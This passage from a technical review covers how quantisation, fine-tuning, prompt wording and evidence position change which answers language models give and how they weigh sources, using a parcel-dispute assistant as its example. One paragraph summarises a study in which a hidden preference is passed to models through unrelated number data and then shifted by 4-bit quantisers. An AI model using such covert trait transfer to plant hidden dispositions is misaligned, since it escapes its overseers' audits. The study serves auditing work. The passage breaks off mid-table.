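| Mistral-7B, ARC | 6 | 80.8% | 71.0% | 68.2% | 15.4% | 0.58 |

The results on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, fit the earlier findings. Accuracy is about the same, but 6% to 8% of the answers flip. Accuracy stayed about the same even at 2 bits, although the same compression raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) clearly above its 8-bit level.

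Vicuna's Winogrande score was identical after quantisation, but 45% of its answers flipped. This is better explained by the model having hardly any preference between the options than by a large effect of quantisation. Winogrande questions have two options, so Vicuna's score of 52% is barely better than guessing, and two sets of guesses disagree about half the time. Dutta and colleagues measured 66% on Winogrande for a Llama 2 model of the same size, and between 8% and 10% of its answers flipped at 4 bits.

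The ARC results need more caution. Rababah and colleagues describe Mistral's correctness agreement of 68.2% as a flip rate of 31.8%, but that figure includes the 16.4% of questions that both versions got wrong. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 64.2% at 8 bits, normally the mildest setting, but fell only slightly more than one further point between 8 and 2 bits. Vicuna's accuracy rose by ten points at 8 bits. These changes suggest that the researchers may have scored the original and quantised models under different conditions, in which case some of the flips have nothing to do with quantisation. They also print the formula for kappa with $1 - P_o$ in the denominator instead of $1 - P_e$, and they report a kappa of 0.76 for Mistral on ARC at 6 bits, although their accuracy and agreement figures give 0.58.

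### From probabilities to changed decisions

Reports on compressed models often give a KL divergence, which doesn't directly show how many decisions changed. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, worked out how to convert one to the other, using 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The copies came from nine methods, including several kinds of quantisation, pruning (setting some weights to zero), removing layers and adding random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. Any change in the top-ranked token counted as a flip, whether or not either token was correct.

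The first finding is that flips grow roughly with the square root of KL. A model computes a score, called a logit, for each token and turns the scores into probabilities. Compression shifts the logits slightly. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the gap between their logits changes by 0.2, the probabilities become about 0.55 and 0.45, total variation is 0.05 and KL is 0.005. If the gap changes by 0.4, total variation doubles to about 0.10, but KL quadruples to 0.020. For small shifts, total variation is proportional to the shift and KL to its square.

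The number of flips also grows in proportion to the shift. A position can flip only if the gap in log-probability between its top two tokens is smaller than the shift. If small gaps are spread fairly evenly, doubling the shift doubles the number of positions that can flip. KL grows with the square of the shift, so the number of flips grows with the square root of KL. If quantisation scheme A has a quarter of scheme B's KL, it therefore causes about half as many flips.

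Felicio's measurements followed this rule closely but not exactly. The fitted exponent differed reliably from one half in 30 of 52 combinations of model and text. The rule held up to about 0.25 nats, which covers 8-bit to 5-bit quantisation by simple rounding and most 4-bit models. It failed at 2 bits, where nearly every decision flipped and the share of flipped decisions could hardly grow further.

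A bigger difficulty is that the number of flips for a given KL varied about fourfold, depending on the model and the text. Most of this variation arises because reports average KL over tokens. For example, two texts of 100 tokens can each have an average KL of 0.01. If every token in the first has a KL of 0.01, the square root at every token is 0.1. If ten tokens in the second have a KL of 0.1 and the rest have a KL of zero, the square roots average only 0.032. We would expect about a third as many flips in the second text, although its reported KL is the same. GSM8K resembles the second text, because a model is nearly certain of most tokens in a worked calculation and a few uncertain ones account for most of the divergence.

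Total variation doesn't have this problem because it is proportional to the shift at each token. Across all 802 copies, the flip rate divided by the average total variation had a median of 1.05, and 95% of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. So an average total variation of 0.06 means about 6% of the top-ranked tokens changed.

A simple case helps explain why the ratio is so close to one. Suppose the model chooses between only two tokens at each position, and compression shifts the margin between them by a small amount $\varepsilon$, towards a tie as often as away from it. Let $\rho$ be the density of margins near zero, meaning the share of positions per unit of margin. A share $\rho\varepsilon$ of positions then have a margin below $\varepsilon$, and the shift flips half of them, so the flip rate is about $\rho\varepsilon/2$.

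For total variation, let $\sigma(g)$ be the probability of the leading token when the margin is $g$. A shift of $\varepsilon$ moves about $\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))\,\varepsilon$ of probability. If margins are spread evenly over the range that matters, the average is

$$\mathrm{TV} \approx \rho\,\varepsilon\int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))\,dg = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

The integrand is the derivative of $\sigma(g)$, and $\sigma(g)$ rises from 0.5 at a tie to 1 when the model is certain, so the integral equals one half. This makes the flip rate equal to the total variation.

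Real models depart from the simple case in two ways. Small margins are more common than larger ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that these effects largely offset each other, though they don't have to. The compressed copies reached a median of only 16% of the proven upper limit on flips for a given total variation. The ratio is an empirical regularity of models whose logits move much as they would under random noise.

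Total variation has a practical advantage over KL when someone compares compressed models across different reports. Felicio took pairs of compressed copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When the two copies came from different models and were measured on different texts, KL ranked the copy with more flips as closer to its original in 10.8% of pairs, and total variation did so in 1.3%. When the model and text were the same, KL was wrong in only 0.2% of pairs, so a company choosing between two quantised copies of its own assistant can use either metric.

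Before generating any data, Felicio registered predictions for how eight of the models would behave on Python programs, which the first analysis had left out. The ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight. But the predicted conversion from KL to flips fell outside its tolerance in five. On other text, the compression methods had nearly all fallen on one KL curve, but on Python they did not do so in any of the eight models. Pruning half the weights, for instance, spread the divergence more evenly over the tokens than other methods did, so KL understated how many decisions pruning changed.

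In a second registered test on three new models, the total variation ratio failed on code too, though by less. It fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite, against a registered minimum of 0.99. A company that uses total variation to estimate flips in a new domain should allow for an error of about a tenth, or more if its model behaves unusually. Felicio recommends that a company count the flips directly if it can run both versions of the model on its own files, since this takes no more work.

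The study doesn't cover fine-tuning, and Felicio warns against assuming that the ratio applies there. Fine-tuning pushes a model towards particular answers, so its logits may not change as they would under random noise. The number of flips also doesn't show how they affect accuracy. Two ways of pruning Gemma 3 4B produced the same KL on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

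### Random noise or a shift in one direction

When accuracy stays the same, answers can still flip because of rounding noise or a consistent shift towards one source, so the company has to look at which cases flipped and in which direction. Suppose 20 answers flipped in disputes between the driver's log and the customer. If about ten moved towards each side, rounding noise is a good explanation. If 18 moved towards the customer, the quantised assistant probably now gives the customer's report more weight, or the log less.

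Much of the evidence suggests that these changes are random noise. Dutta and colleagues found that random changes to the weights also flipped answers while accuracy stayed the same. Felicio found that standard compression methods affected margins much as random noise of the same strength did. At positions with small margins, compression reduced the margin about as often as it increased it. The median share of reductions across 372 copies was 50.4%.

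That symmetry doesn't rule out a consistent shift. If quantisation made the assistant trust customers more, its margin would grow in disputes where it narrowly sided with the customer and shrink where it narrowly sided with the driver. If the two kinds of dispute were equally common, half the margins would shrink even though every shift favoured the customer. To rule out a consistent shift, we would have to sort the cases by which side the cues supported.

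Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) came closer to doing this in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, where they sorted answers by the social groups they concerned. They made five quantised copies of each of ten models and compared the 50 copies with the originals on 13 social-bias datasets. Up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased on datasets where the overall bias score did not change significantly. The 21% came from multi-turn conversations that another model judged, and the figure was 13% to 14% on two multiple-choice datasets.

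Uncertainty explained a large part of these flips. Hua and colleagues measured it by the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options, scaled so that 0 means certainty and 1 means no preference. Across datasets, 10% to 20% of responses with an entropy above 0.66 flipped, while in most datasets under 2% of those below 0.33 did. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip as confident ones. The researchers then trained models to be less certain before quantising them, and flips increased, which supports the idea that being close to a tie causes flips.

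Overall bias scores were as likely to rise as to fall, which is what noise would produce. But after correction for the large number of tests, 11.4% of the comparisons still showed a significant change in the overall score, more than we would expect if each answer had changed independently at random. Bias also worsened by up to 18.6% for some social groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others, and these changes could cancel out in the overall score.

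Those extremes call for some caution, because the largest of many group changes will look big even if all of them are random. The group changes also varied unpredictably between model families, so quantisation doesn't push all models the same way. It may still push one model in a consistent direction, because rounding happens once, when the company compresses the model, and the same errors then affect every case. Those errors could reduce the influence of customers' reports in every dispute, even if nobody intended that.

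Masud and Shefa (2026) show this happening to a preference in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*. They began with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. They prompted one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer pandas and had it write sequences of numbers. Then they fine-tuned other copies, the students, on those numbers. The word "panda" never appeared in the fine-tuning data, but the students gave it a probability of 53% to 56% when asked for their favourite animal. Control models trained on numbers from a neutral copy gave it about 17%.

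The researchers compressed students and controls to 4 bits with two standard quantisers, HQQ and NF4, whose rounding errors differed in size by only about 4%. To separate the trained preference from general changes in the model, they divided the gap between student and controls at 4 bits by the gap at 16 bits. In one student, HQQ raised the panda probability from 53.1% to 60.9%, while the controls fell from 17.3% to 16.9%. The gap grew from 35.8 to 44.0 points, a ratio of 1.23. NF4 cut the same student's probability to 27.9%, and the ratio was 0.27. For the second student, trained from a different seed, the ratios were 1.30 with HQQ and 0.30 with NF4.

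So two quantisers with almost equal errors moved the same preference in opposite directions. Masud and Shefa next shuffled HQQ's errors within groups of 64 neighbouring weights, which kept the sizes of the errors the same. Depending on the shuffle, the gap ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its 16-bit size. It depended more on which weights received which errors than on how large the errors were. The controls moved by less than two points under the two most extreme shuffles, so the changes in the gap weren't general changes in how often the model answers "panda".

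A change can therefore be both random and directed. The shuffled errors were random with respect to pandas, but each fixed shuffle consistently either strengthened or weakened the panda preference across 50 differently worded questions. Over many models or traits, the changes would centre on zero, as in the results of Hua and colleagues, but a particular deployed model could still have shifted a long way.

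Nobody knows how often this happens outside the laboratory. The experiment covers one model, one harmless preference and two training seeds, and Masud and Shefa didn't check systematically whether the compressed models kept their general abilities. The preference was much steadier when they trained it openly, on text about pandas, with the gap staying between 0.98 and 1.04 times its original size under the same two 4-bit quantisers. But open training was also much shorter and changed the weights by a different amount, so they can't tell whether the first preference was fragile because it was learned in a hidden way or because of the size of the weight change.

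Singh and Sajjad (2025) report the most reassuring results in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*. They looked for damage inside several models of roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, quantised to 8 and 4 bits, and found no change drastic enough to discourage quantisation. The models' average confidence and calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies) usually changed little. The share of dead neurons, which stay close to zero whatever the input, was almost the same. In the first layer they examined in OPT-6.7B, for example, it was 23.35% at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits.

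One exception was Llama 2 7B, which lost 14% in accuracy and 13% in confidence on a test of toxic language at 4 bits. The number of salient neurons, those that contribute most to a prediction, fell from 1,487 to 1,113 in Mistral-7B at 4 bits and rose from 966 to 1,104 in the smaller Phi-2. Singh and Sajjad counted these neurons on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions because counting them takes a lot of computation.

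These counts have the same weakness as an accuracy score, because the total would stay the same if every salient neuron stopped being salient and an equal number of others became salient. The counts also don't identify which part of the input a neuron responds to, so the parcel assistant could keep the same number of salient neurons and still rely less on the log. Rababah and colleagues found that, at 2 and 3 bits, the largest distortions were in the query and key matrices, which determine how much each token draws on every other token in the input. A change in evidence weights could plausibly begin there, but the distortion alone doesn't show that the model weighs evidence differently.

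None of these studies measures the cue influence of a piece of evidence before and after quantisation. The closest results come from Hua and colleagues, who used two datasets that vary a person's gender, race or age and ask about income or the risk of default. Quantisation had negligible effects on the overall bias scores for both, which suggests that those attributes did not gain much influence on average. But the answer should ignore those attributes, and a bias score does not measure how strongly a model relies on relevant evidence such as a source's track record. To find out whether 4-bit parameters have changed the weight of the track records, the parcel company would have to swap the records in both versions of the model and compare the effects.

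## Measuring a cue's influence by changing only that cue

A matched contrast is two copies of a file that differ only in one cue, such as the sources' track records. Researchers using matched contrasts have found language models that identify a cue equally well and score the same on settled cases but differ greatly in how much the cue changes their choices. The size of the effect depends on what else is in the file, so two versions of a model can be compared fairly only on the same files.

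### Swapping the track records

In disputes where the driver's log supports "delivered" and the customer's report does not, the influence of the track records is the swap effect:

$$\Delta_{\text{swap}} = \Pr(\text{delivered} \mid \text{driver has the better record}) - \Pr(\text{delivered} \mid \text{customer has the better record})$$

Each probability is the share of files in which the assistant chose "delivered". The effect is 0 if the assistant ignores the records and 100 percentage points if it always sides with the better source. A negative effect means the assistant tends to side with the worse source.

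Swapping the driver's and customer's records works better than improving only the driver's, because both copies of the file then contain the same numbers and have the same length, and any general leaning towards one side cancels out. Suppose the reference version chooses "delivered" in 80% of files when the driver has the better record and 50% when the customer does, while the changed version does so in 40% and 10%. Both have a swap effect of 30 points, although the changed version decides for the customer much more often. The company should also compare the average shares, here 65% and 25%, to detect a shift in that general leaning.

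The swap effect is a net figure. If the assistant moves towards the better source in 30 of 100 pairs and away from it in 10, the effect is 20 points, the same as if it had moved towards the better source in 20 pairs and never away. The company can tell these two cases apart only if it keeps the answers to each pair.

It can be hard to change nothing but the cue. If the company marks the better source as "the official record", it changes both the wording and the source's standing, and the assistant might respond to either. *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, a 2026 test of Google's Gemma 4, deals with this by building ten conditions on one fixed disagreement between two blocks of text. The conditions differ in the heading above each block, the sentence that carries the answer, and how many times an exact phrase appears. The order of the answer options can matter too, so Zhang and colleagues reversed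 the order of the two possible answers in half of their scenarios.

### Why unsettled cases reveal more

If the file includes door-camera footage of the driver leaving the parcel, the assistant should answer "delivered" whichever source has the better record, so we can't tell from a swap effect of zero on that file how it weighs the records. The most informative files are those whose evidence doesn't settle the dispute, and an accuracy benchmark can't score those files.

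Knowledge from training can settle a case in the same way. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes an experiment in which models estimate a quantity after seeing a high or a low number. The same numbers come either from an unrelated random-number generator or from a "reliable reference source". The pull of the numbers is

$$AI = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low})}{\ln(\text{high number}) - \ln(\text{low number})}$$

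If the numbers are 400 and 100 and the estimates are 300 and 150, the index is 0.5. Subtracting the index for the random numbers from the index for the reference source measures how much a number's source affects the model's estimate. But according to the paper, a model that can already produce the exact answer may reasonably ignore both sources, which makes the difference zero for a reason unrelated to trust.

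A file can also be too one-sided to make a good test, even if the other cues don't settle the answer. Suppose a better record for the driver always adds 1 to the log-odds of "delivered". If the other cues put the probability at 50%, the better record raises it to 73%. If they put it at 99%, the better record raises it only to 99.6%, and the company would hardly notice if the record lost half its weight. The best test files are therefore ones where the other cues roughly balance.

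### Varying several cues together

A single matched contrast measures a cue's influence against one background. In a factorial design, the investigator combines every setting of one cue with every setting of the others. Suppose the company varies the track records and also whether the log entry shows the full parcel number or only part of it. The assistant might choose "delivered" in these shares of the files:

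| | Full parcel number | Partial parcel number |
|---|---|---|
| Driver has the better record | 90% | 60% |
| Customer has the better record | 50% | 40% |

The swap effect is 40 points when the log entry shows the full number and 20 when it shows only part of it. The average, 30 points, is the main effect of the records. The difference, 20 points, is the interaction, which means the records matter more when the log clearly concerns this parcel. A company that tested only files with partial numbers would have measured 20 points and might have assumed that was the records' influence in general.

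Zhang and colleagues varied three cues with two settings each, giving eight versions of every scenario. The sources had either good histories, with seven of eight earlier reports confirmed, or poor ones, with four of eight confirmed. The current evidence identified its subject either fully or partly. For example, a photograph might show all of an identifying tag or only the beginning. The reports came from either separate original observations or a single shared one.

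Some of the interactions were large. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the main effect of source history was 23.7 points and its interaction with independence was −37.7, which implies an effect of about 43 points when the reports shared one observation and 5 when they had separate ones. For xAI's Grok 4.3, the corresponding effects were about 35 and 62 points. Small studies can also produce interactions that aren't real. A pilot with 50 scenarios suggested a large interaction between evidence quality and independence, but it did not reappear when the researchers tested six Qwen models on 300 scenarios.

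### Thirteen models on 500 scenarios

The full benchmark contains 500 fictional scenarios, such as a dispute over which cabinet holds a reference binder. Of these, 300 form a tightly matched core, 120 vary the number of sources and how reports reach the model, and 80 use more natural language. The scenarios span 25 domains and ten formats, including email threads, meeting minutes and incident reports.

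Zhang and colleagues sent each model 48 separate requests per scenario, divided into five tracks:

| Track | Requests | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | 28 | Whether the model can state the facts, their origin and the sources' histories |
| Integration | 8 | Effects of history, evidence quality and independence in the factorial design |
| Reliability use | 2 | The swap effect |
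| Cue competition | 8 | Event time against text order, and repeated reports against independent ones |
| Verified reasoning | 2 | Accuracy once a trusted record settles the dispute |

That makes 24,000 requests per model, 9,000 of them with no correct answer. Every request started a fresh conversation, so a model that had named the better source could not see that reply when it made the choice. The table below shows results for seven of the 13 models on the 300 core scenarios. Identification and verified accuracy are percentages, and the other columns are effects in percentage points.

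| Model | Named the better source | Swap effect | Independence | Event time | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 44.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 52.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 70.2 | 68.2 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 55.0 | 25.3 | 96.8 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 98.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 99.7 |
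| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

The event-time effect is how much a model's answers change when a reported event moves from 8:00 to 12:00 and a trusted record already gives the state at 10:00. The record supersedes a report about 8:00, even if the report arrives later. Qwen3.8-27B ignored the swapped histories but responded to event time by 44 points, so it did use some evidence. GPT-6 Sol, from OpenAI, followed the better source every time.

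OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol both named the better source every time and scored 100% on verified cases. But GPT-5.4 responded mainly to whether reports were independent, while GPT-6 Sol responded mainly to the sources' histories. A company that replaced one with the other and checked only cases with known answers would have seen no difference. All the models in the table are separate models, so the results don't show how often an update to a single deployed model causes such a shift.

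Some models may have small swap effects because they don't know the histories well enough to use them, but this doesn't seem to explain every case. Naming the better source is a fairly easy test of that knowledge. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-27B reported both sources' exact counts correctly in only 36.2% of cases, and on the core scenarios it almost never recognised that two equal histories were equal. However, GPT-5.4 reported 94.8% of individual counts correctly and still had a swap effect of only 6.3 points. Adding the exact counts to the prompt raised the swap effect above 20 points in two other 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, but Qwen3.8-27B's stayed at 0.0. Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect was also unchanged when the researchers kept only the scenarios in which it had named the better source correctly both before and after the swap.

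Unusable answers can also make a cue's effect hard to measure. Qwen3.5-4B followed the required answer format less than half of the time, and only 139 of its 300 swap pairs had two valid answers. Those pairs gave an effect of 8.6 points, but depending on the missing answers, the effect across all 300 could be anywhere from −41.7 to 49.3 points. If fine-tuning or quantisation makes the parcel assistant break its answer format more often, the company could mistake the missing answers for a change in how the assistant weighs evidence. Answers also vary between runs of an unchanged model. When the researchers reran three Qwen models on identical requests, between 0.4% and 1.4% of the answers changed.

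### Changing a cue's influence through the prompt

Zhang and colleagues then tried to change the influence of source history without adding any evidence. They ran three Qwen models on all 500 scenarios, using the original prompt and four versions with extra text before the final question. The table gives the swap effect in percentage points.

| Text added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
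|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts, restated in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The ledger and a weighting rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The rule told the model to consider each source's reliability, the quality and independence of the evidence, and when the events happened, but did not recommend an answer. In the two larger models, restating facts already in the prompt gave source history an effect, and the rule raised that effect to about 65 points. Arranging the facts as a ledger barely changed the swap effect. Verified accuracy was 100% for every model with every prompt.

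The 9-billion-parameter model's swap effect hardly changed, but the rule raised the model's response to independent reports from 36.2 to 58.2 points. In Qwen3.5-27B, the rule also reduced the effect of event time by 11.8 points compared with the ledger alone. One instruction can therefore change the weight a model gives to several cues, and it doesn't always change the intended one. The irrelevant text alone cut the effect of text order in Qwen3.5-27B from 41.8 to 16.0 points, so without this control the researchers might have credited that whole reduction to the restated facts.

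These prompt changes show that the same model can go from almost ignoring a cue to relying on it heavily while its accuracy on settled cases stays perfect. A company that rewrites its assistant's instructions should test for such a shift, as it would after retraining. Because only the prompt changed, these results don't show what fine-tuning or quantisation does.

More influence is only an improvement if the cue deserves it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, studied a cue that deserved none. They gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same number, and varied how one source presented its figure. Because the answers were numbers, they measured influence with

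$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\hat{y} - c}{a - c}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's estimate, $a$ is the source's figure and $c$ is the average of the other sources that take a side. The index is 0 if the model stays with the others and 1 if it adopts the source's figure.

In some threads, the source backed its figure with impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 spotted this flaw every time when asked to review the claim alone. In the threads, its index averaged 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. In one thread about customer retention, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning, then estimated around 52% to 55%. The source with that interval gave 49% and the others averaged about 82%, so the index was roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

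Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt made the models discount only the bad statistics, though their standard is strict. A checklist naming the exact errors to look for lowered Opus 4.5's index by 0.39 for impossible statistics, but also by 0.18 for valid ones. A simpler instruction to check that the numbers were consistent was fairly selective, lowering the same model's index by 0.24 for impossible statistics and only 0.05 for valid ones. If the parcel company saw only that statistics had less influence after an update, it couldn't tell whether the assistant had become more discerning or just more sceptical. To find out, it would need contrasts with both good and bad statistics.

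### Estimating weights by regression

The company could also apply Hammond's regression method to its old files without editing them, but the estimates would be imprecise because the log and the customer's report nearly always agree in those files. If half of the files point towards delivery and the two sources agree in 98% of all the files, the correlation between the cues is 0.96. The variance of each estimated weight is then about 13 times what it would be with uncorrelated cues, so the company would need about 13 times as many files for the same precision. Editing the files so that the cues vary independently avoids this problem.

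A regression on choices also doesn't show why a cue has little weight. The assistant may give the log little weight even when it is the only evidence, or only when the customer contradicts it. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, separate these explanations for models that read both text and images. In a typical case, a passage describes the sky as grey, the photograph shows a blue sky, and the model has to give the sky's colour.

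They measure the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer in four situations. With the question alone, the log-odds are the model's prior preference $\pi_0$. Adding only the text gives $s_T$, adding only the image gives $s_V$, and adding both gives $s_J$. The evidence in each source is the change it causes on its own, so $e_T = s_T - \pi_0$ and $e_V = s_V - \pi_0$. By Bayes' rule, an ideal observer who treats the text and the image as independent evidence would simply add these changes to the prior. Barua and colleagues allow a weight on each source:

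$$s_J = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

An ideal observer has $\beta_T = \beta_V = 1$. A ratio $\beta_T/\beta_V$ above 1 means the model favours text more than the strength of the text's evidence justifies.

The parcel assistant could be tested with the log in place of the text and the customer's report in place of the image. Suppose the prior log-odds of "delivered" are 0.5, the log alone adds 2.0 and the report alone subtracts 1.5. With both sources present and both weights at 1, the log-odds are 1.0. If an update halves the log's weight, they drop to 0, a tie. They also drop to 0 if the weight stays at 1 but the log alone now adds only 1.0, perhaps because the quantised assistant reads logs less well. The assistant's choices in the dispute would be the same in both cases. To tell whether the log's weight or its effect alone had changed, the company would need the assistant's token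 probabilities on files with a single source.

Barua and colleagues tested four open models of roughly 3 to 10 billion parameters on 2,765 such conflicts. They blurred the image to six levels and replaced six different shares of the passage's words with random ones, giving 36 combinations. For each model and dataset, they fitted the weights by minimising the squared error between predicted and observed log-odds on the 11 combinations in which at most one source was degraded. They then tested the weights on new examples from the 25 combinations in which both were degraded.

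The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variance in three models and 69% in Google's Gemma 3. A rule that followed only the more confident source explained 22 to 35 percentage points less, so the models were blending the two sources. Fixing both weights at 1 lowered the explained share by 14 to 32 points. Letting the weight of one source depend on the strength of the other explained almost no additional variance.

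The biases differed between models. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight of images, while the ratio ranged from 0.96 to 1.27 for Gemma 3 and from 1.06 to 1.45 for Qwen2.5-VL. Yet Qwen3.5 tended to follow the text on RealworldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes. When each was shown alone, the text moved the log-odds by an average of 4.77 and the image by 1.65. Multiplying these by the model's weights, 0.477 for text and 0.707 for images, gives contributions of 2.27 and 1.17. The model followed the text because the text's evidence was stronger, even though the model discounted it more. Someone who counted only how often the model followed the text would have concluded that it was biased towards text.

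If the weights are a property of the model, they shouldn't depend on how the researchers weaken the evidence. To check this, Barua and colleagues blacked out parts of the images and rewrote the passages to support their answers less clearly. Weights from the first experiment predicted the new results almost as well as weights fitted to those results. Across the models, including three larger ones, the ratio of the two weights changed by a median of 4.5% and always by less than 10%. A company comparing two versions of a model can use these figures as a reference, because a much larger change in the ratio would be hard to attribute to the choice of test material.

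The smaller biases are less certain. Qwen2.5-VL's ratio on RealworldQA was 1.44 when the researchers fitted individual examples but 1.09 when they fitted averages. The log-odds also don't fully predict the answers users see. When the models reasoned before choosing, their choices matched the sign of the log-odds in only 75% to 82% of cases where the choice didn't depend on the order of the options. The study compares different models, so nobody has yet used this method to show that quantisation or fine-tuning changes a weight.

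### When a measured weight fails to carry over

The steady weights of the vision-language models may be an exception. In the factorial design of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol's choices moved by 0.7 points when the reports came from independent observations instead of a shared one. In the cue competition track, where two messengers passed on either the same observation or separate ones, independence moved the same model's choices by 42.3 points.

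Part of the explanation is that the factorial design left little room for independence to have an effect. Source history had an effect of 94.3 points on GPT-6 Sol in that design, so the share of choices for one answer was at least 94.3% with good histories and at most 5.7% with poor ones. Independence could therefore have changed the average share by at most 5.7 points. The other design did not vary source history, so independence could have a larger effect there. The figure of 0.7 is weak evidence that GPT-6 Sol disregards independence, because source history had already decided nearly every case.

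A scenario's wording can also change the measured effect of a cue. GPT-5.4's swap effect was 6.3 points on the core scenarios and 16.2 on those in more natural language, while Qwen3.8-27B stayed at 0.0 and GPT-6 Sol at 100.0 on both. Zhang and colleagues wrote all the scenarios themselves, and they caution that the benchmark doesn't fully capture naturally occurring evidence or long interactions. Because a profile of cue effects describes a model under particular conditions, the parcel company should build its contrasts from its own files and give both versions the same contrasts.

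Sometimes a test doesn't isolate the cues it names. Image researchers have long used a cue-conflict test to find out whether a classifier relies on shape or texture. It contains 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. The score is the number of images that the classifier labels by shape, divided by the number that it labels by either shape or texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, argue that this score can mislead in three ways:

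- Many images don't show both cues clearly. When people tried to identify the textures, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect.
- The score is a ratio. A classifier that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.
- The test considers only a small set of preselected labels, so it can credit a classifier with recognising a cat when its real first choice was a rabbit.

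Their replacement uses 6,000 images that isolate shape or texture as far as possible. It measures sensitivity to each cue separately, by how high the correct label ranks among all the classifier's labels. People agreed much better on these textures, at 0.80. Kim and colleagues then applied both tests to ResNets, a family of image classifiers, as they quantised the models from 32 bits down to 2. As precision fell, the preference for shape rose on the standard test but fell on the revised one, where sensitivity to both shape and texture also fell.

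A cue's relative influence can rise even as the model relies less on both cues. If a classifier goes from labelling 40 images by shape and 60 by texture to labelling 20 by each, its shape score rises from 0.40 to 0.50, although it now labels half as many images by shape. The parcel company should therefore record the influence of the log and of the customer's report separately, because tracking only their relative influence could hide such a decline.

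The disagreement doesn't prove that the revised test is right about preference. Kim and colleagues support the test partly by showing that its results match their expectations, such as that training aimed at shape increases the preference for shape. Presenting cues in pure form also measures how well a classifier can use each cue, which may differ from which cue it follows when the two conflict. The ResNets' ordinary accuracy fell along with their precision, so this change wasn't hidden.

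## Position, length and summaries in long inputs

When the parcel company attaches forty pages of correspondence to each file, the driver's log entry may move from the second line to page 23. If a dispute goes on long enough, the file outgrows the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), and software replaces the older pages with a summary.

Moving the evidence, surrounding it with more text or summarising it can each change how much it affects the answer, even though the model's parameters stay the same. A change caused by a summary is especially easy to miss, because the model may give the same answer from the summary as from the full record but then respond quite differently to the next fact.

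### Moving the evidence

In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu and colleagues found that models were more accurate when the evidence was near the beginning or end of a long input than when it was in the middle. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes later studies that found the same U-shaped pattern when models had to combine several facts, and a more severe version outside English. It adds that large models reading natural text usually do better with evidence near the end than near the beginning.

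Newer experiments show that the U-shaped curve is not universal. In *Lost at the End* (2026), models answered questions about images, drawing on up to 20 retrieved passages. They used the evidence best when it came first, and in five of six combinations of model and test, performance did not recover when it came last. *Mixing Matters* (2026) gave several model families the same ten documents. All did well with evidence at the end but differed in how they handled evidence at the beginning. Changing the prompt layout altered the curves as much as changing the model family did. These results are exploratory, but they suggest that a company should retest the assistant after redesigning its file template.

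Fine-tuning also changes how much position matters. *LongCrafter* (2026) compares copies of the same models fine-tuned on different collections of long documents. The researchers placed the relevant document 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th among 20 candidates. Copies trained on the researchers' own collection found it almost every time in every position. As the document moved later, the success rate fell to about 71% for a copy of Llama 3.1 8B trained on another collection, and to 40% for a copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on a third collection. A company that always put the evidence first in its tests would have missed most of this difference.

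Finding a document is easier than weighing it against others. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested how models weigh evidence using real biological data. The models read the results of related experiments and estimated the probability that a hypothesis was true. In one test, the researchers put a strong supporting result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10 of a ten-item list and filled the other places with the same neutral results in the same order. They subtracted the average log-odds for the three later positions from the log-odds for the first. The difference is measured in decibans, each of which multiplies the odds by about 1.26.

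| Model | First-position bias (decibans) |
|---|---|
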